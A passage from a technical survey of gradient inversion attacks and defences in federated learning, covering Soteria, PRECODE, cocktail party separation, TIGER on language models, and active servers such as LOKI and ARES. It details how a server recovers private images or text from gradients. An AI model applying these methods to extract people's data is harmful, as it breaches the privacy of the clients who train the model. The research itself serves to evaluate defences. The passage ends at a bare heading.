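The norm with subscript 0 counts the entries that differ, so the client may change at most ε entries. It aims to choose the changes that move the reconstruction furthest from the original.

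The client solves this approximately by scoring each entry rᵢ as ‖rᵢ (∇f(rᵢ))⁻¹‖₂ and setting the ε entries with the highest scores to zero. Here f is the part of the network before the defended layer, and ∇f(rᵢ) describes how entry i responds to small changes in the input. That gradient is a vector, so its inverse must be something like a pseudo-inverse, which makes the score rᵢ divided by the gradient's length. This is roughly how far the input would have to move to make the entry zero. An entry of 2 with a gradient of length 0.1 scores 20, while an entry of 3 with a gradient of length 1 scores 3, so the client zeroes the entry of 2 first.

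The client uses r′ only for the defended layer's weight gradient, which becomes d r′ᵀ. Each zeroed entry of r′ produces a column of zeros in that gradient. The client still computes the prediction, the loss and the gradients of all the other layers from the true r, so training is barely disturbed, but the server receives those other gradients unaltered.

Each example has its own set of zeroed entries, so a column of the batch-averaged gradient is certain to be zero only if every example zeroed that entry. The other columns still carry contributions from the examples that did not zero the corresponding entry.

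### What the bound assumes

Sun and colleagues call the defence provable because of this theorem:

‖X − X′‖ ≥ ‖r − r′‖ / ‖∇f‖

The denominator is the largest factor by which the early layers can stretch a small change in the input. If that factor is 4 and zeroing moves the representation by 2, then X′ is at least 2/4 = 0.5 away from X.

The proof assumes that f has an inverse at r and at every permitted r′, which is rarely true of image classifiers. In the network used for the correlation table, the second fully connected layer receives 120 numbers computed from a picture of 3,072 numbers, so many different pictures must have almost the same representation. An r′ with zeroed entries might also not be the representation of any picture. The proof also treats a first-order approximation as exact, although setting large entries to zero is not a small change.

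A weaker bound holds without these assumptions. Let L be the largest factor by which f stretches the distance between any two inputs. Any input whose representation is r′ is then at least ‖r − r′‖/L from X. But L is the maximum over all pairs of inputs, so it can be very large, which makes the guaranteed distance very small.

Even a sound bound of this kind limits only an attacker who looks for an input with representation r′. The server doesn't have to do this, and it also has the gradients of the other layers, which the client computed from the true input and which the theorem doesn't cover. The paper's "certified robustness" therefore doesn't limit every possible attack. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, also conclude that Soteria offers no provable privacy protection.

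### Accuracy compared with pruning and noise

Sun and colleagues compared Soteria with two common defences: pruning, which zeroes the smallest entries of the whole model's gradient, and adding Gaussian or Laplace noise. They trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 32, with 100 devices that each held 100 images from each of two classes.

Soteria could make the reconstructions unrecognisable with no loss of accuracy. To make them unrecognisable, the other defences lost up to 6% accuracy against the attack of Zhu and colleagues and up to 9% against that of Geiping and colleagues. When no defence was allowed to reduce accuracy, Soteria produced up to 160 times the reconstruction error of the others. In one CIFAR-10 example, the picture became unrecognisable once Soteria had pruned 50% to 60% of the defended layer, but it stayed recognisable even when ordinary pruning removed 80% of the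 whole model.

A second theorem is that federated averaging still converges under the defence if the losses are strongly convex. Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, and the accompanying experiment uses logistic regression.

The devices trained with batches of 32, but the attacks were on batches of one image. Sun and colleagues chose this as the attacker's best case and expected Soteria to do better with larger batches. That is reasonable for attacks on individual images, but their correlations suggest it may not hold for class averages. They tested the defence only against the two image attacks, and ran the stronger one, by Geiping and colleagues, for only 120 iterations.

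### Attacks that get round the defended layer

*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) deleted the gradient of the layer defended by Soteria and ran gradient matching on the remaining gradients for 4,000 iterations. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a batch size of one, and a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. Soteria pruned 80% of the largest fully connected layer, which held about 80% of the network's weights.

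The reconstructions were almost perfect early in training and became worse over the first ten epochs, which is also typical of undefended networks. A higher pruning rate wouldn't have helped, because the attacker discards the whole defended layer. The attacker doesn't need to know which layer the client defends, since it can try each one in turn. The attack also worked when the client defended the second-largest layer instead.

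This result shows that protecting the representation at one layer isn't enough. It doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' claim that representations are the main source of leakage, because the remaining gradients included those of two fully connected layers, each carrying representations of its own.

Luo and colleagues instead kept the defended layer and copied the defence. Their attacker finds the zeros in the client's gradient and sets the same entries of the dummy gradient to zero, so that the two remain comparable. On MNIST, this raised the PSNR of reconstructions under Soteria from 10.8 to 38.7 decibels and improved LPIPS from 0.648 to 0.016. The attack also defeated ordinary pruning, raising PSNR from 12.9 to 36.1 decibels. In their larger comparison on CIFAR-10, Soteria did no better than no defence. Reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.847 with it and 0.841 without it.

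Yue and colleagues attacked larger batches, using 16 ImageNet pictures and five local passes. They searched for a small version of each picture, which cut the unknowns per picture from 49,152 to 3,072, and then sharpened the result with a neural network trained on public images. The reconstructions were close to the originals, apart from some artefacts, even with Soteria at 80% pruning. This suggests that Soteria also fails at batch sizes above one, but the evidence at 16 consists mainly of example pictures, and a sharpening network can add plausible detail that was never in the gradient.

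### PRECODE

PRECODE also protects a representation, but it changes the network's forward pass as well as the gradient. The client inserts a module before the output layer. This module converts the representation into the means and spreads of a set of Gaussian variables, draws a random value for each, and turns these values back into a representation. When the server runs gradient matching, the module draws new random values at every iteration, so the dummy gradient keeps changing direction and the search does not converge.

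Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, who designed PRECODE, later tested it against their own attack in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (2022). They first confirmed that PRECODE stops the usual attack on a fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, it reduced SSIM from 1.00 to 0.01, with accuracy at 59.80%, compared with 59.91% without the module. They then matched only the gradients of the layers before the module, and SSIM returned to 1.00, although the search took about three times as many iterations as on the undefended network.

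PRECODE still gave convolutional networks some protection. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the same attack reached an SSIM of 0.16 with PRECODE and 0.56 without it. On a vision transformer trained on MNIST with PRECODE, the attack reached 0.55, which is above the 0.4 that Scheliga and colleagues treat as the limit for adequate privacy.

On a fully connected network, the attacker doesn't need to search. Balunović and colleagues divided the first layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient, as described earlier for a batch of one, and recovered the images perfectly, with a PSNR above 150. Scheliga and colleagues answer that the client can block this by removing the biases. But with a single image, the weight gradient alone still reveals the image, up to a scale factor.

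Luo and colleagues treated the random values as further unknowns and searched for them along with the image. PSNR on MNIST rose from 3.6 to 57.4 decibels. Yue and colleagues' attack on batches of 16 also produced images close to the originals under PRECODE.

Scheliga and colleagues responded by adding noise to the layers before the PRECODE module, which are the ones their attack exploits. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered SSIM to 0.17, with an accuracy of 59.64%. Without PRECODE, the same noise left SSIM at 0.63, and ten times as much protected the images but lowered accuracy to 55.69%. On MNIST, PRECODE with noise of 0.01 left SSIM at 0.47, above their own limit. They attacked one image at a time throughout.

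### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent evaluations still treat Soteria as a strong defence. *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes replacing the gradient with one sampled from perpendicular directions, reports that Soteria did 2% to 18% better on some measures but was much weaker against attacks that use image generators. But CENSOR's defence is vulnerable to an attacker who knows when it is applied. Luo and colleagues applied it only in the first five epochs, as its designers recommend, and attacked later ones. The PSNR of the reconstructed images rose from 8.2 to 16.4.

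Luo and colleagues concluded from these failures that a defence should change every entry of the gradient in a way the attacker can't undo. Their *SVDefense* splits each layer's gradient into its singular components, which are outer products ordered by size, and sends only the largest ones. Clients with less balanced classes send fewer components because their data are more exposed. On CIFAR-10, SSIM was 0.14 with SVDefense, 0.25 with Gaussian noise and 0.84 without a defence.

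*SVDefense* has a weakness at small batch sizes. With one example and one step, a fully connected layer's gradient is a single outer product, so it has only one component. The client always sends at least one component, so it sends this gradient unchanged. If nearly all of a client's images belong to one class, the largest component is also likely to resemble that class's average, which Sun and colleagues set out to protect.

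Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, compared Soteria with several newer defences on a ResNet-18 under five published attacks. They also proposed a defence, NODE, which adds noise exactly perpendicular to the true gradient and scales it to keep the cosine similarity between the true and defended gradients fixed, for example at 0.2. In the table, CI-Net, which uses a generative network, is the strongest of the five attacks on undefended models.

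| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 mean SSIM, five attacks | Chest X-ray accuracy | Chest X-ray SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21% | 0.55 | 91.19% | 0.95 |
| Pruning | 89.66% | 0.22 | 86.11% | 0.36 |
| Soteria | 89.20% | 0.25 | 89.01% | 0.96 |
| NODE, similarity 0.2 | 90.30% | 0.10 | 89.79% | 0.29 |

Soteria reduced accuracy by about two percentage points on both datasets, whereas the original experiments found no loss. On CIFAR-10, ordinary pruning was slightly better than Soteria on both accuracy and mean SSIM. On the X-rays, Soteria stopped the three older attacks almost completely, with SSIM below 0.04, but CI-Net reconstructed the images as well as if there had been no defence.

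NODE has the best figures in the table, but Ren and Zhang ran the same five attacks on every defence, so the comparison doesn't show how well NODE would resist an attack designed for it. Like Soteria's, their safety bound covers only an attacker who looks for an input whose gradient equals the defended one. They also claim a differential privacy guarantee, but the fixed angle makes this doubtful. A server that knows the similarity is 0.2 can multiply the length of the defended gradient by 0.2 to get the exact length of the true one, and a differentially private message wouldn't reveal an exact figure computed from private data.

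## Separating mixed representations in batches of up to 1,024

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) recovers individual representations, not just class averages, from gradients averaged over as many as 1,024 images. The attacker is a passive server with almost no access to data similar to the clients'. On a large image network, the reconstructions were rough at every batch size but hardly worse at 1,024 than at 32.

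### Gradient rows as mixed recordings

Each row of a fully connected layer's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the batch's representations. In matrix form, G = AZ, where G is the gradient, the rows of Z are the representations, and A holds the sums' coefficients, which the server doesn't know.

Recovering Z from G is a blind source separation problem. In the standard example, four people talk at once at a cocktail party while four microphones record different blends of their voices. The task is to recover each voice without knowing how strongly each microphone picked up each speaker. In the attack, the examples correspond to the speakers and the neurons to the microphones.

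In the two-example batch used earlier, the rows of G were (0.5, 3.25, 1.5) and (−1, 5.5, 0). Twice the first row minus the second gives (2, 1, 3), and two-thirds of the first plus one-third of the second gives (0, 4, 1). These are the two private representations, so the server needs only the four numbers 2, −1, 2/3 and 1/3 to recover them from G. These numbers form the unmixing matrix U, with UG = Z. For a batch of B examples, U has B² entries, however long the representations are. *SPEAR* also looks for a B × B matrix, but finds it exactly by using the zeros that ReLU leaves in the error signals.

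### How independent component analysis finds the sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) starts with a random U and adjusts it until the rows of UG look like unmixed signals. Sums of independent signals tend towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so the attack looks for rows whose entries are far from Gaussian. It measures non-Gaussianity by averaging log cosh²(ax)/a² over the entries x, where a is a constant.

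With that criterion alone, the search could find the same source many times. To prevent this, Kariyappa and colleagues first whiten the gradient by recombining its rows so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Uncorrelated sources then correspond to perpendicular rows of U, so the attack penalises pairs of rows that point in similar or opposite directions.

The server can also use what it knows about the sources. For images, the attack penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. Representations that have passed through a ReLU have many zeros and no negative entries, so the attack favours sparse rows whose nonzero entries all have the same sign. It accepts either sign because ICA can't recover a source's sign or scale.

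Kariyappa and colleagues measured how much each criterion matters by removing one at a time from an attack on batches of 32 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. With all the criteria, LPIPS was 0.081. Removing the non-Gaussian criterion, the one most characteristic of ICA, had the least effect, raising LPIPS to 0.092. Without smoothness it rose to 0.368. Without distinctness, the attack recovered the same picture several times and LPIPS rose to 0.546. The main results give 0.164 rather than 0.081 for the same network, dataset and batch size. This difference is unexplained, so the comparison between criteria is more informative than the scores themselves.

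ICA separated the representations in VGG-16 very well, although it is less obviously suited to representations than to images. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) points out that ICA's standard examples are continuous signals such as sound or pictures, and that embeddings lack this structure.

### Two stages on VGG-16

VGG-16 starts with convolutional layers, so ICA recovers only the representation that enters the first fully connected layer. A second stage uses feature inversion to find an image whose representation points in the same direction as the recovered one.

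The first stage loses little information besides sign and scale. In tests on ImageNet photographs, most recovered representations had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the true ones, and similarity fell only slightly in larger batches. When Bouros and Liavas reran this stage, the average similarity was 0.948 at batch size 16 and 0.919 at 256. Different pictures tend to have dissimilar representations at this layer, so these scores are well above chance.

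The second stage probably loses much more. VGG-16 reduces a picture of 150,528 numbers to a representation of 25,088, so quite different pictures can fit the same representation. Kariyappa and colleagues give these average LPIPS scores over five batches, where lower scores mean more leakage:

| Batch size | Gradient matching | Separation, then feature inversion | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
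| 32 | 0.536 | 0.483 | 0.392 |
| 64 | 0.594 | 0.493 | 0.430 |
| 128 | 0.609 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| 256 | 0.652 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| 512 | out of memory | 0.507 | out of memory |
| 1,024 | out of memory | 0.509 | out of memory |

Gradient matching worsened by 0.116 between batch sizes of 32 and 256, while separation worsened by only 0.026 between 32 and 1,024. Above 256, gradient matching no longer fit in the memory of a machine with eight graphics cards. This limit doesn't reliably protect clients, since an attacker could buy more memory.

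The table doesn't include feature inversion of the true representations, which would show exactly how much the second stage loses, but the combined attack gives some indication. Adding gradient matching to feature inversion improved LPIPS by 0.091 at a batch size of 32, but by only 0.026 at 256. The gradient evidently contains detail about the pictures that the recovered representations lack, but this detail becomes harder to use as the batch grows.

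The number of unknowns explains much of the difference between the two methods. Gradient matching searches for every pixel of every picture at once, which is 4.8 million unknowns at a batch size of 32 and 38.5 million at 256. The unmixing matrix has 1,024 entries at 32 and 65,536 at 256. Feature inversion also searches for pixels, but it can work on one picture at a time, so a larger batch doesn't make each search harder.

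Newer versions of gradient matching still become less effective as batches grow. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks vision transformers during low-rank fine-tuning and uses the gradients of their position embeddings to position parts of the image correctly. At a batch size of 4, this improved an existing attack's LPIPS from 0.153 to 0.042. The gains were smaller at 16 and 32, where averaging obscured the position information.

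### A small network where separation also decays

Kariyappa and colleagues also attacked a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. Its first layer receives the pixels directly, so separation recovers the pictures without feature inversion. The table again gives average LPIPS.

| Batch size | CIFAR-10, gradient matching | CIFAR-10, separation | Tiny-ImageNet, gradient matching | Tiny-ImageNet, separation |
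|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.283 | 0.101 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
| 16 | 0.390 | 0.160 | 0.234 | 0.143 |
| 32 | 0.491 | 0.197 | 0.368 | 0.164 |
| 64 | 0.569 | 0.352 | 0.620 | 0.217 |
| 128 | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.687 | 0.232 |
| 256 | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.388 |

On CIFAR-10, separation performs much better than gradient matching at small batch sizes and equally well at the largest. For a batch of B images with d values each, gradient matching has B × d unknowns and separation has B², which is d/B times fewer. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so separation has 384 times fewer unknowns at a batch size of 8 but only 12 times fewer at 256.

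The size of the search can't fully explain the difference, because U has 65,536 entries at a batch size of 256 on both datasets, yet separation did much better on Tiny-ImageNet. The number of pixels probably matters too. Each position in a picture gives the server another observation of the same mixing weights, and Tiny-ImageNet pictures provide 12,288 observations, four times as many as CIFAR-10 pictures.

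### The limit set by the number of neurons

ICA needs at least as many mixtures as sources, so the attack requires a batch no larger than the number of neurons in the attacked layer. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest using larger batches to prevent the attack. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 4,096 neurons, so a batch of 1,024 is well below the limit. In the small network, a batch of 256 is exactly at the limit.

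A shortage of neurons doesn't explain most of the decay on CIFAR-10. Bouros and Liavas ran the cocktail party attack on a network with hidden layers of 512 neurons. LPIPS was 0.517 at a batch size of 128, almost the same as the 0.521 in the original experiment with 256 neurons. Doubling the width should have helped more if the shortage were the main problem, although the networks also differ in depth.

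Only active neurons count towards the limit. If a ReLU neuron is off for the whole batch, its row of the gradient contains only zeros. Bouros and Liavas found that ten or fewer of the 512 neurons in the second layer of a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet were active.

The limit applies to the total number of examples that contribute to a message. In the conference version of the paper, Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to federated averaging for networks whose first layer is fully connected. Each training step adds a mixture of that step's inputs to the weights, so the phone described earlier, with 600 examples in batches of 10, sends a mixture of 600 sources. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates, the server still receives a mixture, but with more sources.

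### Constraints from several layers

The cocktail party attack uses the gradient of one fully connected layer, while an attack by Bouros and Liavas combines the gradients of several. From each layer's gradient, a server can work out the space in which that layer's input representations lie and discard reconstructions that fall outside it. Bouros and Liavas added this constraint to gradient matching in two forms. The hard form searches only within the space at the first layer, while the soft form searches everywhere but penalises distance from the space. Each form has a linear version and an affine one. The affine version also uses the fact that dividing each row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a weighted sum of the input representations, with weights that add up to 1.

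The attacker is again passive and has no data resembling the clients'. On Tiny-ImageNet, the soft affine version reached an LPIPS of 0.054 at a batch size of 16, 0.092 at 128 and 0.331 at 256. The cocktail party attack did worse, scoring 0.156, 0.274 and 0.394. That network used LeakyReLU, which lets a small part of negative signals through and so keeps every neuron active. With ordinary ReLU, few neurons in the second layer were active and the ranking reversed. At a batch size of 128, the soft affine version scored 0.664 and the cocktail party attack scored 0.275.

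On VGG-16, the comparison depended on whether the server knew the labels. The table gives the average cosine similarity between recovered and true representations, so higher scores mean more leakage.

| Batch size | Cocktail party attack | Hard linear, labels unknown | Hard linear, labels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.948 | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| 32 | 0.921 | 0.863 | 0.992 |
| 64 | 0.922 | 0.791 | 0.991 |
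| 128 | 0.933 | 0.676 | 0.982 |
| 256 | 0.919 | 0.614 | 0.957 |

The cocktail party attack ignores labels, so its scores are the same whether or not the server knows them. Scores for the hard linear attack decline steeply when labels are unknown but barely decline when they are known. Knowing the space narrows the search, but the server still has to find B points within it, and labels seem to make gradient matching much better at finding them. Servers can sometimes infer labels from the gradient, so the column for unknown labels may understate the risk.

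### What an average LPIPS hides

An average LPIPS doesn't show how many people's pictures leaked. Suppose a recognisable reconstruction scores 0.3 and a failed one 0.7. The VGG-16 average of 0.483 at a batch size of 32 would then mean that 17 pictures leaked, and the average of 0.509 at 1,024 would mean 489. But the same averages could come from batches in which every picture scores about 0.5 and none is recognisable. Kariyappa and colleagues' explanation is closer to the first interpretation, since they attribute separation's better averages to the larger number of pictures it recovers.

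In Bouros and Liavas's experiments on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures, the cocktail party attack and the soft affine attack had nearly the same average LPIPS (0.162 and 0.161) but very different outcomes. The cocktail party attack tended to recover more of the pictures, while the subspace attacks produced sharper copies but sometimes recovered one picture twice and missed another.

Bouros and Liavas then set the assumed batch size to 32 pictures for both attacks and scored the best 16 reconstructions. The soft affine score improved to 0.034, while the cocktail party score stayed at 0.162. The extra attempts gave the soft affine attack another chance to recover the pictures it had missed. Choosing the best 16 favours the attacker, but the cocktail party attack had the same advantage and gained nothing from it. An attacker who doesn't know the batch size should guess high, because underestimating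 it made the results worse.

Neither paper counts the originals recovered to within a stated LPIPS threshold, so neither gives an estimate of R(B).

### Text recovered through subspaces

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) applies the subspace idea to language models. The gradient of an attention layer's query weights gives the space spanned by the representations of all the tokens in the batch. The attack starts with random token embeddings, runs them through the first 15 layers and adjusts them until their representations at every layer lie in that layer's space. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. The server is passive and doesn't need the labels, but it must know the batch size and the length of each text.

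In a decoder, the type of model used for chatbots, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attack can recover one token at a time. In an encoder, each representation depends on the whole text, so the attack has to recover all the tokens together. The table shows ROUGE-1, a measure of token overlap between reconstructions and originals, for 16-token texts. LAMP is an older gradient-matching attack.

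| Batch size | TIGER, decoder | TIGER, encoder | LAMP, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 90.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 87.8% | 15.2% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 80.9% | 16.0% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 71.0% | 18.5% |
| 16 | – | 60.3% | 23.3% |

LAMP's scores more than double as the batch grows, probably because of how they are calculated, since larger batches are unlikely to make its task easier. Kalikman and colleagues pair reconstructions with originals in whatever way gives the highest total score, which produces more chance successes in larger batches. Chance successes may also account for some of TIGER's score at a batch size of 16, and a fresh-batch baseline R₀(B) would show whether they do.

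For the encoder, the total number of tokens mattered more than the number of texts. With 256 tokens in total, ROUGE-1 was 64.5% for one long text and 60.3% for 16 short ones. The attack loses its signal when the total number of tokens reaches the layer's width, the same limit described earlier for language models.

Batch size had a larger effect on the decoder when the gradient was noisy. With noise too weak to noticeably affect the model's accuracy, ROUGE-1 fell from 95.9% for a single text to 39.7% for eight. Without noise, it fell only from 98.8% to 92.2%.

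Duplicates were also a problem here. The encoder attack includes a term that forces the reconstructed texts to fill the entire revealed space. When Kalikman and colleagues removed this term, none of ten attacks on batches of four recovered four different texts, and in three of the attacks all four reconstructions matched the same original.

### An active server that isolates activations

The attacks above work on whatever model the clients are training. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more powerful server that can set the model's weights and biases but can't change its architecture, which clients would be more likely to notice.

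The server gives every neuron in a fully connected layer the same weights but a different bias, which divides the images into bins, much like the inserted layer in the radiology experiment. It can then isolate the representation of any image that is alone in its bin. The earlier layers must preserve enough information to reconstruct the image from this representation, so the server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and makes the later ones pass their input through nearly unchanged. It then searches for an image that fits the representation and has few frequency components, since natural images usually need only a few.

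*ARES* also gives a formula for the expected share of images that are alone in a bin, which is close to a leakage rate. For one layer of 1,024 neurons, the share is about 94% for a batch of 32 (roughly 30 images), 89% for 64 (roughly 57) and 64% for 256 (roughly 164). A second fully connected layer can separate images that shared a bin in the first. With 1,024 neurons in each layer, the expected share is still over 80% at a batch size of 384. Measured rates differed from the formula by 3.5% on average.

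Image quality fell more abruptly. On CIFAR-10, average PSNR was 92.3 decibels at a batch size of 32, 90.5 at 64, 85.0 at 128 and 37.1 at 256. The decline up to 128 makes no practical difference, because rounding pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file limits PSNR to about 59 decibels. The average of 37.1 could mean either that every picture is a good copy, or that 30% are practically perfect at 95 decibels and the rest are unrecognisable at 12.

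The score of Scale-MIA, an earlier active attack, fell much less as batches grew, from 28.5 decibels at a batch size of 32 to 27.1 at 256. But its server needs some of the clients' training data to train a decoder, whereas ARES assumes only that the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and have a sparse form.

Gong and colleagues report that the four passive attacks they tested produced no meaningful images at a batch size of 256. They didn't test the cocktail party attack, so their comparison doesn't show that large batches protect clients from a passive server. An active server takes a greater risk of discovery, since a client who inspected the model could notice a layer whose neurons all have the same weights.

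## Exact recovery and the share of a batch it reaches

When a server isolates one example at one neuron, it recovers that example's input to the layer exactly, apart from rounding errors. The leakage rate R(B) is then the share of the batch that the server isolates, so it needs no similarity threshold. This share depends mainly on how the batch size compares with the number of neurons in the layer, and a one-line formula predicts it well for one common type of active attack. For a long time, passive servers could recover only small batches exactly, but a method from September 2026 recovers nearly all of a batch of 128 photographs if the network begins with a fully connected layer.

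### One example at one neuron

An example activates a ReLU neuron when it makes the neuron's weighted sum positive. Otherwise, the neuron outputs zero and the example's error signal there is zero, so the example adds nothing to the neuron's gradients. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the server can recover that example's representation r by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, just as with a batch of one. Averaging over the batch divides both gradients by B, which cancels, so the division works equally well for a batch of 1,000.

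The recovered r is raw data if the fully connected layer comes first in the network. It can also be raw data if convolutional layers come first and the server is active. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets each convolutional filter to zero except for a single 1 at its centre, so the picture passes through unchanged.

In an ordinary convolutional network, r is an intermediate representation, which the server still has to invert. On VGG-16, with batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, *SPEAR* recovered representations with an average cosine similarity of 0.984 to the true ones, compared with 0.939 for the cocktail party attack. After the same inversion step, the pictures had an LPIPS of 0.362 for *SPEAR* and 0.388 for the cocktail party attack. Nearly perfect representations improved the pictures only slightly, which supports the earlier sign that most of the loss in picture quality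 comes from the inversion.

### The bin formula

An active server can sort the images into bins, as in the radiology experiment. *The Resource Problem of Using Linear Layer Leakage Attack in Federated Learning* (Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues, 2023) studied the version from Robbing the Fed (Fowl and colleagues, 2022), which uses thresholds to divide images by a property such as average brightness. The server gives all the neurons identical outgoing weights, so an image has the same error signal at every neuron it activates. Subtracting neighbouring neurons' gradients therefore isolates a bin.

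Suppose each image is equally likely to fall into any of k bins, independently of the others. An image is alone if all the other B − 1 images miss its bin, and each of them misses it with probability 1 − 1/k. The expected leakage rate is therefore

R(B) = (1 − 1/k)^(B−1)

For B = 64 and k = 256, the expected share of the batch recovered exactly is (255/256)^63, or about 78% (50 images). Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues measured a rate of about 77% at this size, and the attack recovered 50 of 64 images from the one client whose reconstructions they show.

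When k is large, the formula is close to e^(−B/k), so the rate depends almost entirely on the ratio of batch size to layer width. The rate is about 78% with one image for every four bins, 37% with one image per bin and 14% with two. Isolating 99% of the images would take about 100 bins per image. The table applies the formula to a layer of 256 bins.

| Batch size | Images per bin | Expected rate | Expected images recovered |
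|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/8 | 89% | 28 |
| 64 | 1/4 | 78% | 50 |
| 128 | 1/2 | 61% | 78 |
| 256 | 1 | 37% | 94 |
| 512 | 2 | 14% | 69 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2% | 19 |

The number of images recovered rises until there is about one image per bin, then falls because most images share a bin. A large enough batch therefore protects more people in total, but only if the server, which chooses the layer's width here, keeps it the same.

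Uneven bins lower the rate. If half of the 256 bins receive 90% of the images, the expected rate at a batch size of 64 falls from 78% to 67%. To make the bins even, the server must know how brightness varies across the clients' images. *LOKI* reports that random thresholds can cut the leakage rate on CIFAR-100 by over 20%. But a server can learn better thresholds from the first round of training. On OrganAMNIST, a set of medical images, this increased the number of images recovered in the next round by 62%.

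### Many clients and many steps

Secure aggregation effectively makes the batch larger for the server. Robbing the Fed compensates by widening the layer in proportion to the total number of images. With 1,000 clients of 64 images each, it recovered 48,992 of the 64,000 images, or 76.5%. However, the inserted layers added 6 gigabytes to the model and nearly 22 seconds to an update that otherwise takes about two.

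*LOKI* avoids most of this overhead by sending each client different convolutional filters, so each client's weight gradients occupy a separate part of the sum. A layer of 256 neurons is then enough for any number of clients with 64 images each. Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues found that such a design adds only 18 megabytes for 1,000 clients if the software stores only the non-zero weights. The server can also tell which client each image came from.

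*LOKI* also works on federated averaging. In one experiment, 100 clients each made five passes over 64 images in batches of 8. The server recovered 82.7% of the images on CIFAR-100, 81.3% on Tiny-ImageNet and 76.7% on MNIST. The first two rates exceed the 78% that the bin formula predicts for a single step. The attack scales the weights so that, once an image has activated a neuron, the next training step changes that neuron too much for later images to activate it. If two images would have shared a bin but are processed in different steps, the server can therefore still recover the first. Extra local steps help this attack for that reason, although they hinder gradient matching.

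### The convex-hull limit

In trap weights, an active attack by Boenisch and colleagues, the server gives each neuron random weights whose negative values are slightly larger in magnitude than the positive ones. Few examples then activate each neuron, and some neurons may respond to only one. The attack needs no inserted layers and no subtraction between neighbouring neurons.

*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on attacks of this kind. Each neuron makes a flat cut through the space of possible inputs, with the examples that activate it on one side. It can isolate an example only if a flat cut can separate that example from all the others. Only examples at the corners of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every example, can be separated this way. If the only feature is age, for instance, a neuron can isolate the youngest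 or oldest patient, but nobody in between.

For B random examples with d features each, the expected number of recoverable examples grows no faster than:

- B^((d−1)/(d+1)), if the examples are uniform in a ball
- (log B)^(d−1), if they are uniform in a cube
- (log B)^((d−1)/2), if they follow a standard normal distribution

With two features and a ball, the first limit on the number of recoverable examples is proportional to the cube root of B. Making the batch eight times as large only doubles this limit, so the maximum leakage rate falls to a quarter. For any fixed number of features, the rate tends to zero as B grows.

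The hull limit matters much less for images. Every example is normally a corner if the batch has no more examples than features, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. Yet trap weights with 1,000 neurons recover only about half of a batch of 100, probably because random cuts miss many corners, which the hull limit doesn't account for.

*Cutting Through Privacy* avoids the limit by using many rounds. The server shifts the cuts between rounds and tracks how the client's gradient changes, until it has placed each example in its own strip. This perfectly recovered batches of up to 4,096 examples, including tabular data. But the client has to return a gradient over its whole dataset every round, and a phone might take part only once.

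### Exact recovery by a passive server

*SPEAR* works without tampering or isolated examples. In an untrained network, each example activates about half of a layer's neurons, so about half of its error signals are exactly zero. From the gradient, the server knows the B-dimensional space that contains every example's list of error signals. It picks B − 1 neurons at random and finds the one direction in that space that is zero at all of them. If a single example leaves all those neurons inactive, this direction is normally that example's list of error signals, up to scale, and has many other zeros. Otherwise the direction is a mixture of several examples' lists with few other zeros, and the server discards it.

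The chance of a lucky pick is roughly B/2^(B−1), which is 1 in 2,048 for a batch of 16 and about 1 in 350,000 for a batch of 24. Each example added to the batch nearly doubles the work, so *SPEAR* stops being practical at a batch size of about 25. On a network 200 neurons wide, it recovered 99% of batches of 20 but only 63% of batches of 24, even with up to two billion picks.

Its 2025 successor, *SPEAR++*, starts from a random direction and adjusts it to make the result as sparse as possible. The server is still passive and needs no knowledge of the data. The table shows the share of 100 CIFAR-10 batches that *SPEAR++* recovered almost perfectly.

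| Layer width | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

Wider layers allow near-complete recovery of larger batches, but not in proportion to their width. In the table, a twentyfold increase in width, from 200 to 4,000, raises the largest batch size with near-complete recovery only from 20 to 150. The ratio of batch size to width therefore doesn't determine the result by itself, although it does for bins.

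These figures count only batches recovered in full, so they can understate R(B). In a small test at a batch size of 100, *SPEAR* used rough reconstructions from gradient matching to guide its search. It failed on four of ten batches, but in those four it still found more than 97 of the 100 directions it needed.

### Peeling

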